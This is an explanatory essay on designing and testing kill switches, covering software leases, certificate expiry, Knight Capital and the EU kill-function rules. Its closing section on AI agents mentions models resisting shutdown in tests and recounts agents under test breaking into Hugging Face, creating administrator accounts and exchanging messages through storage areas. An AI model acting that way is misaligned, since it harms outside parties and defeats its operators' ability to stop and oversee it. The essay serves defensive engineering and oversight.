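A copy stops when its lease runs out, whether the operator refused to renew the lease or an attacker blocked the renewal. The time a copy can keep running after a refusal is therefore the same as the time an attacker must block the channel to cause a false stop. With a 24-hour lease renewed every hour, both are almost a day. An operator who wants a faster stop must accept that a shorter attack can cause a false one.

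Ordinary faults matter much less than attacks. Under the ten-minute lease, a copy tries to renew four times before its lease runs out. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is one in 100 million. A copy makes about 263,000 attempts a year, so it would stop by accident about once in 380 years. A company with 1,000 copies would lose one this way two or three times a year, and the other 999 would keep running. An attacker can make all the attempts fail together, so whether the copies stop depends only on how long the block lasts.

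The renewal server can raise an alarm when a copy misses two renewals in a row. Engineers would then have six minutes to fix the connection before the copy stopped.

Operators can also combine a lease with an ordinary stop order. The order stops the program in seconds if it arrives, and an attacker who blocks it delays the stop by ten minutes at most. A longer lease is then more acceptable, since the operator has to wait for it to run out only when the order fails. But the combination doesn't reduce false stops, because an attacker can still block the renewals.

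### Clocks, renewal servers and unfinished work

Leases depend on clocks. If a copy's clock runs slow or the renewal server's clock runs fast, the copy keeps working after its lease has expired by the server's clock. The operator may then think that the old copies have stopped and start a replacement while they are still running. The opposite errors make a copy stop early, which is inconvenient but doesn't leave a revoked program running. A copy's clock that loses 1% adds about six seconds to a ten-minute lease and more than 14 minutes to a 24-hour one, so the operator should wait a little longer than the lease before assuming that every copy has stopped.

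The two clocks don't have to show the same time. Gray and Cheriton note that the server can give the lease as a duration, as long as neither clock drifts too far. The copy should then count from the moment it sent its request, so that an attacker can't extend the lease by holding the reply. Suppose a copy asks for a ten-minute lease at 12:00 and an attacker holds the reply until 12:07. If the copy counts from the reply's arrival, it will run until 12:17, even though the lease expires on the server at 12:10. The attacker could keep that copy running much longer after it is revoked by storing several replies and releasing them one at a time.

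A renewal server may crash too. Gray and Cheriton's server has to respect the leases it granted before a crash, and the easiest way is to store the length of the longest one and wait that long after restarting. An operator also has to make sure that withdrawn permissions stay withdrawn, because a server that restarts from an old backup still listing the program as permitted will start renewing the program's leases again.

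The file server in the 1989 design was a single machine, and therefore a single point of failure, as emptysqua.re's *Leases* observes. Most operators would want several renewal servers. But if any one of them can renew a lease, the operator has to withdraw permission at all of them. Suppose there are three servers, each with a 1% chance of being down when a copy needs it and a 1% chance of missing the operator's withdrawal, all independently:

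| Renewals a copy needs | False stop | Failed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.000001 | 0.030 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.030 | 0.000001 |

Requiring two of the three servers keeps both errors low and prevents an attacker who captures one server from either keeping a program running or stopping it. As with key holders, the real error rates are higher than these figures if the servers share a weakness. For example, a single flood can disconnect all three servers if they are in the same building.

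Finally, a copy's actions may still take effect after its lease expires. A payment that a copy sends one second before expiry may reach the bank a minute later. A copy can also check its lease, freeze for 20 seconds because the machine is busy, and then carry out an action it no longer has permission to take. Checking the lease immediately before each important action makes this less likely. If an action can take up to 30 seconds, the copy should not start it in the last 30 seconds of its lease.

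The system that receives the program's requests can close the gap completely if it also checks the lease. The renewal server numbers the leases, and the program attaches the current number to each request. Once a storage system has recorded that lease 41 is over, it rejects any request with that number, however late it arrives.

### What happened with web certificates

The web has tried both designs on a large scale. A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. The organisation that issues it, called a certificate authority, gives it an expiry date. Anyone who steals a website's key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate, so the authority needs a way to revoke it before it expires.

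For years, the main method was an online check called OCSP, in which the browser asked the authority's server whether a certificate was still good. Browser makers had to decide what to do when no answer came. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by Adam Langley of Google's Chrome team, calls rejecting the certificate in that case "hard-fail" and accepting it "soft-fail". Browsers used soft-fail, which amounts to stop on signal.

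They had practical reasons. The authorities' servers sometimes didn't answer, and hotel Wi-Fi often blocked the check until the guest had logged in on a page whose own certificate needed checking. Most importantly, with hard-fail an attacker could have made thousands of websites unreachable by flooding one authority's server. When Google's server for these checks once went down, soft-fail let people still reach its websites in browsers such as Firefox and Safari, as agwa.name explains.

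But soft-fail didn't protect people from a thief with a stolen key. To use the key, the thief has to intercept traffic between a victim and the website, and can then usually block the check as well. In ImperialViolet (2012), Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". But he said a soft-fail check on a program's signature still helps when someone emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key, because the sender usually can't interfere with the victim's network. Stop on signal works well against an attacker who can't reach the control channel.

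The online checks were also expensive. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, was answering about 12 billion a day, according to Feisty Duck. It shut the service down in 2025, citing the cost and the risk that the checks could reveal which sites people visited. It still publishes lists of revoked certificates.

Langley suggested in 2014 that the answer would probably be certificates that expired within days, and the industry has moved some way towards that. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) lists 25 of the 30 participating authorities as voting yes. According to Encryption Consulting, the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March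 2029.

Apple's Clint Wilson made the proposal. In *Voting Period Begins*, Wilson (2025) argued that revocation works only if several parties act. The authority has to revoke the certificate, which it doesn't always do on time, and the browser has to receive notice of the revocation. Expiry requires only that the browser compare two dates, and Wilson called it "incredibly reliable".

Browser makers rejected hard-fail and later supported short lifetimes. Both are forms of stop on silence, but short lifetimes can tolerate a much longer silence. With hard-fail, an outage of a few minutes could have locked out visitors whose browsers had no recent answer stored. With short lifetimes, the website renews its certificate well in advance, and visitors don't contact the authority. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises renewing about two thirds of the way through the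 lifetime, which gives a site with a 45-day certificate about 15 days to spare if the authority goes silent.

Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. These contain no address for checking revocation, as heise online's *Let's Encrypt* reports, so they rely on expiry alone. A site that renews its certificate two-thirds of the way through that period would have about 53 hours left before it expired. According to Encryption Consulting, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026, far less than that margin.

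The six-day certificates are optional, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reported that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default. As of July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, although it will cut the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 in February 2028. The slow timetable is understandable, because many site owners still renew by hand and their sites would go offline if they forgot. But even under the 2029 limit, a thief could use a stolen key for up to 47 days, which is much shorter than 398 days but still far too long for most kill switches.

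### Stop paths outside the program

A stop order and a lease both work only if the program obeys them. A copy that has frozen or that an intruder has altered may not. Browsers avoid this problem by rejecting an expired certificate whether or not the website cooperates. For other programs, the operator needs some way to stop the machine or cut it off without the program's help.

Many servers contain a small separate computer, with its own network port, that can turn the server off even when the operating system has frozen. Administrators reach it through a management network that ordinary traffic doesn't use. A remotely controlled power strip can do the same for simpler equipment. If the management network has its own cables and switches, a flood of traffic on the public network won't affect it. But an intruder who gets into the management network can turn off every server at once, so it needs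 its own keys and as few users as possible.

An operator can also isolate a machine by blocking its port on the network switch. The program keeps running but can't send payments or attack other machines, and investigators can examine it later. Isolation works especially well with a lease, because it cuts off the renewals and a program that honours its lease then stops by itself. A program with stop on signal keeps doing whatever work it can do locally, because isolation also blocks the operator's stop order. When someone reconnects the machine, the program may carry on where it left off.

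Clusters of servers use these methods automatically. Suppose servers A and B share a set of disks, and only one may write to the database at a time. B is the one writing when it stops responding. A can't tell whether B has crashed or the cable between them has broken. If A takes over while B is still writing, the two will corrupt the database. So A first makes sure B can't write, by turning off B's power through the management network or by having the storage system refuse B's requests. Engineers call this fencing. A waits for confirmation before it takes over. If none comes, the database should stay offline, because B may still be writing.

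When only the cable between them has broken, both servers are healthy, and each may try to turn the other off. A third server can prevent this if the cluster requires a quorum of two out of three before any server may fence another. B can also fence itself with a hardware watchdog, which works like systemd's but resets the whole machine. This is another form of stop on silence, and it works even if a program has frozen.

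Each of these paths is independent only if everything it needs keeps working when the program fails. For example, an engineer may need the company's login service to reach the power controls, and that service may run on the servers she wants to turn off.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Facebook's engineers ran into this on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), somebody doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that connects Facebook's data centres, but the command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

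A form of stop on silence then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran its domain name servers. If one of these sites lost contact with the data centres, it stopped announcing its location to the rest of the internet, because the loss suggested that its own connection was faulty. This works well when one site fails, because users go to another, but this time all the sites lost contact at once and stopped announcing their locations. The servers were still working, but nobody could find them. Citing Cloudflare, *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) puts the first burst of changes at about 15:40 UTC and the withdrawal of key routes at 15:58. The outage lasted nearly six hours.

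The engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network, and the separate management route was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on the missing domain names. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where tight physical security delayed them. Once they were inside, the equipment was hard to modify because Facebook had built it to resist intruders.

The engineers were trying to repair a network rather than stop a program, but a stop order would have had to travel the same routes. The sites could have been set to keep announcing themselves if most of the others had gone silent too, since a fault that hits every site at once is unlikely to be local. This wouldn't have reconnected the data centres, but it might have kept some of the engineers' tools working.

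Facebook argues that much better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a fair argument for locked doors and hardened routers, but it doesn't explain why the management route failed together with the main one, and Facebook gives no reason in its account. ThousandEyes, which sells network monitoring, lists the lack of separate management access as one of the four causes of the outage.

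### Which design to choose

The choice depends on how harmful each error is and how often silence would cause it. Let *a* be the number of times a year that the channel goes silent for longer than the lease while the program ought to be running. Let *b* be the number of times a year that the operator needs to stop the program and the order can't get through. Stop on silence is the better choice if

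*b* × harm of a failed stop > *a* × harm of a false stop

Suppose the link to a program fails for more than ten minutes five times a year, so *a* = 5. The operator needs an emergency stop once in five years, and one time in four the order can't get through, so *b* = 0.05. A ten-minute lease is worthwhile only if a failed stop does more than 100 times as much harm as a false one. If the operator uses a 24-hour lease and the link is down that long only once in 20 years, *a* falls to 0.05, and a failed stop only has to do slightly more harm than a false one. The harm on the left should then leave out the first day's damage, which a 24-hour lease can't prevent.

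Past outages are a poor guide to *a* if an attacker would profit from a false stop, because the attacker will cause extra silences. The operator should also ask who might want to block a stop order, since an intruder who is making money from a captured program will block the order exactly when the operator needs to send it.

Parts of the same program can follow different rules. A bank's service could keep showing customers their balances through a long silence but stop sending large payments after ten minutes.

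A smart meter should use stop on signal, cutting the supply only when it receives an off command. If meters cut the supply whenever they lost contact with the energy company, anyone who could flood the company's network with traffic could black out a city. If an off command doesn't arrive and a customer keeps her power for an extra week, the company loses very little money.

Stopping when contact is lost suits a program that a security firm uses to test a client's network by attacking it. If the program kept running without contact, it might attack a machine it was supposed to leave alone, and the firm couldn't order it to stop. If it stops unnecessarily, the firm has to rerun part of the test.

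## Testing the switch and stopping without new damage

A stop order or a lease is of little help if the operator's staff don't know when to use it, or discover during an emergency that it doesn't work. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares but had no agreed way to stop the program that sent its orders to the exchanges.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

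The program, called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the failure to one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still had Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, seven servers handled orders with that setting correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child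 orders after it had filled the parent order.

SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 per second of the failure.

Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, the unexplained shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, so exceeding it had no effect. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind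 when trading was heavy.

SMARS also had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

In one attempt at a repair, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. That left Power Peg on those servers, while incoming orders still carried the setting that switched it on, so the seven began to fail in the same way as the eighth. Going back to the previous version, though a natural response to a bad update, keeps the program running and works only if the engineers have guessed the cause correctly. If they had disconnected SMARS first, a wrong guess would have delayed the repair without causing more trades.

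Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

### Three ways to stop

Engineers who build factory machines choose among three ways of stopping them, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 calls stop categories. Each has a rough equivalent in software:

| Category | In a machine | In software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the process or switch off the server |
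| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Refuse new work, finish or undo the current transaction, then exit |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Freeze the program and preserve its memory and data |

Cutting the power to a machine can be dangerous. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet would drop its load, and a heavy saw blade may take longer to stop without power than with an electric brake.

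Killing a program at once doesn't rely on the program to shut itself down, so it suits a program that is doing severe damage or that an intruder controls. But it does harm when it leaves work half done. Suppose a payment service takes $100 from one account and is killed before adding it to another. A well-designed database treats the two changes as one transaction and, when it restarts, undoes the transaction if it is incomplete. But it can't recall an instruction that has already reached another bank. If a trading firm kills the program that placed an order, the order may stay on the exchange, where someone can still accept it.

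A short calculation helps in choosing between an immediate and a controlled stop. If a service starts 200 payments a second and each takes half a second, about

200 × 0.5 = 100

payments are under way at any moment. If staff need $20 worth of time to sort out each interrupted payment, killing the service costs $2,000. A controlled stop that takes five seconds avoids this cost, but it is worthwhile only if the fault does less than $400 of damage a second while the service is closing. Knight was losing more than 400 times as much.

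A controlled stop also relies on the faulty program to recognise when it has finished. Power Peg could never have finished an order because it had lost its counter. The operator should therefore set a time limit and kill the program when time runs out.

Freezing a program helps investigators because its memory may hold the only copy of an intruder's tools. But a frozen program may still hold locks on database records that other programs need. It also leaves its work unfinished, and if it resumes an hour later, it may act on out-of-date prices or balances. IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, to be used as an emergency stop. An operator can follow the same rule by copying the frozen program's memory for the investigators and then ending the process.

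Some parts of a system may need to stop immediately while others stay on. Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the exchanges at once and cancelled any orders still waiting there, but it needed its record-keeping systems running to find out what it had bought and sold.

### Starting again

When SMARS stopped sending orders, Knight still held the unwanted positions and had to get rid of them. An operator needs a plan for what the program leaves behind, and shouldn't restart it until someone has found the cause and checked which version of the code every copy is running. At Knight, that check would have shown that the eighth server was still running old code.

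It is safer to restart one copy first, with low limits on what it may do, and compare the work going in with the results coming out. Starting every copy at once can also overload the database they share. Requests also build up during a stop. If customers send 1,000 requests a minute and the service can handle 1,200, a half-hour stop leaves 30,000 waiting. The restarted service reduces that backlog by 200 a minute, so it needs two and a half hours to catch up. Customers will resend some payments while they wait. If each payment has its own number and keeps it when resent, the service can reject the duplicate.

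An operator can let one person order a stop but require several to approve a restart. This way, one engineer under pressure can't restart a program that is still faulty. The rule also makes false stops last longer, so it suits programs that do more harm when they malfunction than when they are off.

### What to measure in a drill

Suppose a company practises stopping 200 copies of its payment service. At 9:48 an engineer decides to stop the service, gets the necessary approvals and sends the order at 10:00. Within 20 seconds, 194 copies confirm that they have stopped. Of the other six, four have stopped but could not report it, and two keep running until engineers stop them by hand. The bank receives the last payment 95 seconds after the order. When the machines reboot that afternoon, three copies start again. The next morning, the company takes 70 minutes to bring the service back.

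The last action came 95 seconds after the order. If the company had relied on the copies' own messages, it would have recorded 20 seconds, so it should take this measurement at the bank. It should also record the 12 minutes before the order, because in a real emergency the service would have kept doing damage while people looked for someone to approve the stop.

The share of copies confirmed stopped is 97%. The company should calculate this share from all the copies in its register, and treat any copy that doesn't respond as running until someone has checked it. If it counts only the copies that responded to the stop order, the result will always be 100%.

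Three copies returned, and the company would have missed them if it had ended the drill at lunchtime. It should keep watching until every machine has rebooted and every scheduled task has run at least once.

The company should test separately for false stops. It can send the copies orders they ought to reject, such as one with the wrong signature, a repeat of last month's order or an expired one. If the copies use leases, it can also block their renewals for less time than the lease allows. Any copy that stops in these tests has a fault that an attacker could use. The company should also count unexplained stops between drills.

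The restart took 70 minutes if the service was processing payments correctly at that point. Counting only the time until the machines were back on, as in CrowdStrike's 2024 recovery figures, would make the restart look faster.

Some drills should take place with the main network down, to find out whether stopping the software depends on anything that fails with the network. The instructions and the phone list, for example, may be stored there. Facebook's repairs in 2021 depended on systems that had failed along with its network.

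In other drills, one key holder should stay out of reach without warning the others. Under the three-of-five rule from the earlier example, where each holder is reachable 90% of the time, a stop fails for lack of approvals 0.86% of the time. With one holder away, three of the other four have to answer, and the failure rate rises to 5.2%. Under a two-of-five rule, it rises from 0.05% to 0.4%.

Each drill should begin with a fault, such as "the service is paying everyone twice", and leave the staff to work out how to stop it. When Knight first assessed its controls in 2011, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked as intended. According to the SEC, Knight didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so the assessment couldn't reveal that a control was missing.

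### What successful drills can prove

If a switch fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A switch that fails one time in ten would still pass all 30 of 30 drills about 4% of the time.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* successes, engineers usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

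This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Any higher failure rate would produce such an unbroken run less than 5% of the time.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3.0% | just over 8 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

If a switch works in all *n* drills, and *n* is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/*n*. Monthly drills therefore can't show that a switch fails less than once in a thousand uses. Drills are much better at finding serious faults. If a switch fails half the time, five drills have a 97% chance of revealing it.

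One failure in 30 drills raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%. The company will presumably repair the fault, but the earlier successes are weaker evidence about the repaired switch. Strictly, the count starts again after any important change to the program or the switch.

The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble the emergency. Thirty successful drills on weekday mornings, when everyone is at their desks, don't put a limit on the failure rate at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Stopping 300 copies in one drill doesn't count as 300 drills, because the copies share the same code and received the same order.

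A company can test some parts of the switch far more often than the whole. If it uses the real stop command to take one copy out of service each day, it will have tested that command 300 times in ten months. But if it has tested the key holders only 30 times, it still can't claim a 1% failure rate for the whole switch, because the key holders alone could fail in nearly one emergency out of ten.

### The kill function in European trading rules

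Since January 2018, firms in the European Union that trade by algorithm have had to have a "kill functionality". Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), it must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

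*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, lets a firm use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button that cancels everything. One decision must still be able to trigger the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because SMARS would have sent new ones and nobody could cancel the trades it had already made. Other parts of the regulation come closer to what Knight needed. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm or trading system without causing disorder in the market, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions left over. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Such a limit, properly set, would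 probably have stopped Power Peg early.

Firms mostly review themselves. Each year the risk management staff write a report on whether the firm complies, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. The firm must test its emergency arrangements annually, and these must cover the loss of systems, staff or data centres. It must periodically check that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. A yearly stress test covers the kill function and other controls, using twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

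Supervisors have published little about how well kill functions work. AFM's *Algorithmic trading* (2021), a report by the Dutch markets regulator, lists kill function failures among real incidents but gives no details. It found that in most of the firms that trade with their own money, compliance staff could use the kill function or contact someone who could. The AFM added that having a kill function did not by itself satisfy the rule on compliance staff.

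Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The FCA, the British regulator, examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate controls for checking orders before they reached the market. But some left parts of the regulation out of their self-assessments, and some ran simulations that lacked sophistication or seemed to cover too few market conditions. The FCA published no finding on whether the firms' kill functions worked.

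Interviews also suggest that firms comply willingly but unevenly. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* is based on 2021 interviews with 19 people who worked for or with British firms. It concludes that most of their firms had made a real effort, but that fatigue, complacency and cost pressures were among the main threats to the controls. The interviewees came from the author's professional network, so they may not be typical.

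The most recent guidance is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding. It follows a 2024 review, which found that most firms had controls to check orders before they reached the market, but that their practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch logic. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend or end it without the supplier's consent. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, the check that Power Peg had lost. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the Dutch regulator AFM asked investment firms and banks to build the briefing into their risk management.

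Neither the FCA's review nor ESMA's briefing gives figures for how quickly firms' kill functions worked or how often they failed. The regulation has probably left few trading firms without a kill function, but the published findings don't show how many of these functions would work in an emergency.

### Testing on a live system

A common objection is that drills can cause the outages they are meant to prevent, and Knight's history supports it. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was mistakenly still using that data to generate automatic price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its list for future exercises and changed that desk's system. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking whether another system could also send erroneous orders.

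The European regulation avoids this danger by requiring firms to run stress tests without affecting live trading, but this makes the tests less realistic. According to *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, many respondents to an earlier ESMA review felt that the required stress tests produced artificial results. Proposals for improving them included more interaction between test systems and live ones.

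Staged tests are a reasonable compromise. The staff first talk through a shutdown, then carry it out on a separate test system. Next they stop one live copy at a quiet hour, then a tenth of the copies, and finally the whole service during a period announced to customers in advance. Before each stage, they agree on what results would make them call off the test and how they would restore the service. The FCA found trading firms introducing new algorithms in a similar way, slowly and starting with small trades that staff watched closely.

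The early stages leave a lot untested. A test system probably won't include the forgotten server or the colleague's old installation file. Stopping one live copy may show that a controller replaces it, but it can't show whether a shared bug would make all the remaining copies ignore the order. Stages help only if someone checks the result of each one. Knight installed its new code on SMARS in stages over several days and still missed a server.

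The last stage can't be run on some systems. An electricity company can't black out a city to test its meters, though it can disconnect a few hundred meters in a laboratory. It can also send every meter a signed practice order, which the meter checks and acknowledges without cutting the supply. This tests the keys, the network and the register of meters, but not the switch itself. The practice order needs to be a separate command rather than a general practice mode, which an attacker could turn on to make the meters acknowledge real orders without obeying them.

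Most services stop occasionally for upgrades or repairs. An operator who uses the emergency switch for these planned stops gets a full test with no extra downtime. A trading firm could use its kill function at the close of each day and reach 300 trials in a little over a year. Those trials would show little about how the kill function performs in a busy market, so the firm would still need an occasional drill during trading hours, with small orders and a low loss limit.

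## Applying the steps to AI services and agents

A trading firm usually runs all of the program it wants to stop, but a company that uses an AI agent may run only part of it. The agent's code may be on the company's servers while its requests go to a model in another firm's data centre, and it may act through an account at a bank. Each firm can cut off its own part, and the company needs to know what would still be running afterwards.

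### The parts of an agent

The model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn a request into a reply, a process called inference. Providers such as OpenAI keep many copies of a model loaded on their servers and use them to answer requests from all their customers.

A model only produces replies, so it needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to act as an agent. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a next step, such as opening a web page, and the harness carries it out, adds the result to its record and prompts the model again. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often on several computers.

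The agent also needs credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, to use other systems. It needs a network connection to reach them, and hardware to run on. An operator can cut off any of these without the model's cooperation, which matters because models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests.

### A fleet of 1,200 agents

Suppose a company has 1,200 agents that check suppliers' invoices and pay them. The harnesses for 1,080 of them run on the company's cluster, and the other 120 on employees' laptops. 900 of the agents depend on one provider's model, and 240 use the same provider but switch to a second one if the first stops responding. The last 60 use a model whose weights the company has downloaded onto a rented server. A forged notice then leads all the agents to start paying a thief.

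| Cut-off | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The first provider closes the company's account | 900 agents | 240 agents that switch provider and 60 that use the downloaded model |
| The company sets the number of harnesses on its cluster to zero | 1,080 agents | 120 agents on laptops, and any jobs that agents have started elsewhere |
| The bank revokes the agents' credentials | New payments by all 1,200 agents | Payments the bank has already sent, and whatever else the agents do |
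| The company blocks the cluster's outside connections | Outside actions by 1,080 agents | The laptops, and any damage inside the cluster |
| The company cuts the cluster's power | 1,080 agents and every other program there | The laptops and the rented server |

If the provider closes the account, 300 agents keep paying the thief. The other 900 can't act, but their harnesses may still be running and could carry on when the account reopens. If the company also stops the harnesses on its cluster, and the laptops have the same mix of models as the rest of the fleet, the number still paying is

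120 × 300/1,200 = 30

The bank can stop those 30 as well, so the company should call the bank first and then stop the harnesses. The company still has to find the laptops, because an agent without bank access can keep sending emails or deleting files. A stop command that worked on 99% of the agents would leave about a dozen running.

Revoking credentials works well only if the agents have their own. If they share an account with the payroll software, revoking its credentials also stops payroll. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each one an identity whose access they can revoke. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, recommends credentials that expire, which work like a lease.

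The switch to a second provider is the hardest part to judge. Companies add it so that an outage doesn't halt their work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises them not to depend on a single provider, partly in case a government or developer shuts a model down. The switch protects companies from a false stop, but it also lets a dangerous agent keep running after one model is shut down. An operator can keep the protection and still stop the agents in an emergency by making them all use a gateway that holds the list of permitted providers, then emptying the list.

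No developer can switch off weights that other people hold. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a copy can run it on machines they own or rent, where only they, their hosting company or the police can stop it. Large models need expensive hardware, and a hosting company might notice someone using it, but smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

### How OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026

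In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The wider incident involved about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated environment for testing), according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account of how the company found and stopped the agents.

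OpenAI could have stopped the agents before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought down an internal server that supplied software packages. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that agents had been exchanging messages.

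The compromise of Hugging Face's main systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert on 19 July, after which the company cut off the agents in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Linked its agents to the break-in, stopped the active tests, blocked the test from running again and restricted network access |
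| 23 July | Had reports that all work using the model family had stopped, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down one more version of the model, which had seen little use |

The first cut-offs came fairly quickly, within about a day of the alert. But the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days by then, so they only limited further damage. The last known version stopped ten days after the alert and six days after the reports that everything was down. It resembles the forgotten copy on a test server, which a full register would have revealed.

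Ending the tests did not remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. They also started rebuilding the affected cluster and its database.

The main failure was the decision on 27 June. Like Knight Capital on the morning of its losses, OpenAI had an alert and people who could have acted on it. Stopping the test needlessly would have delayed research by a few days, which is far less harmful than a break-in at another company. A written rule to stop any test that scanned outside its assigned machines would have made the decision easier. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that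 the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their review covers 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates and completeness of the later shutdown.

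### Commercial kill switches for agents

In November 2026, CrowdStrike began selling an AI Kill Switch as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring AI agents inside a company. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the company says a security team can end an agent where it runs, prevent it from starting again and cut off its access to the company's network. Those steps are sensible because ending an agent isn't enough if a supervisor restarts it. But CrowdStrike's announcement included no independent test of how often the switch works or how long it takes.

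This kind of switch can stop only agents on systems the product covers. In the invoice example, it could stop the harnesses on the cluster and perhaps the laptops, but not a copy on a contractor's unmanaged computer. An intruder who took over the management console could presumably use it to stop a company's legitimate agents, so the console needs the same protection as any other stop key.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Mitiga has its own products to sell, but the events of 27 June support him.

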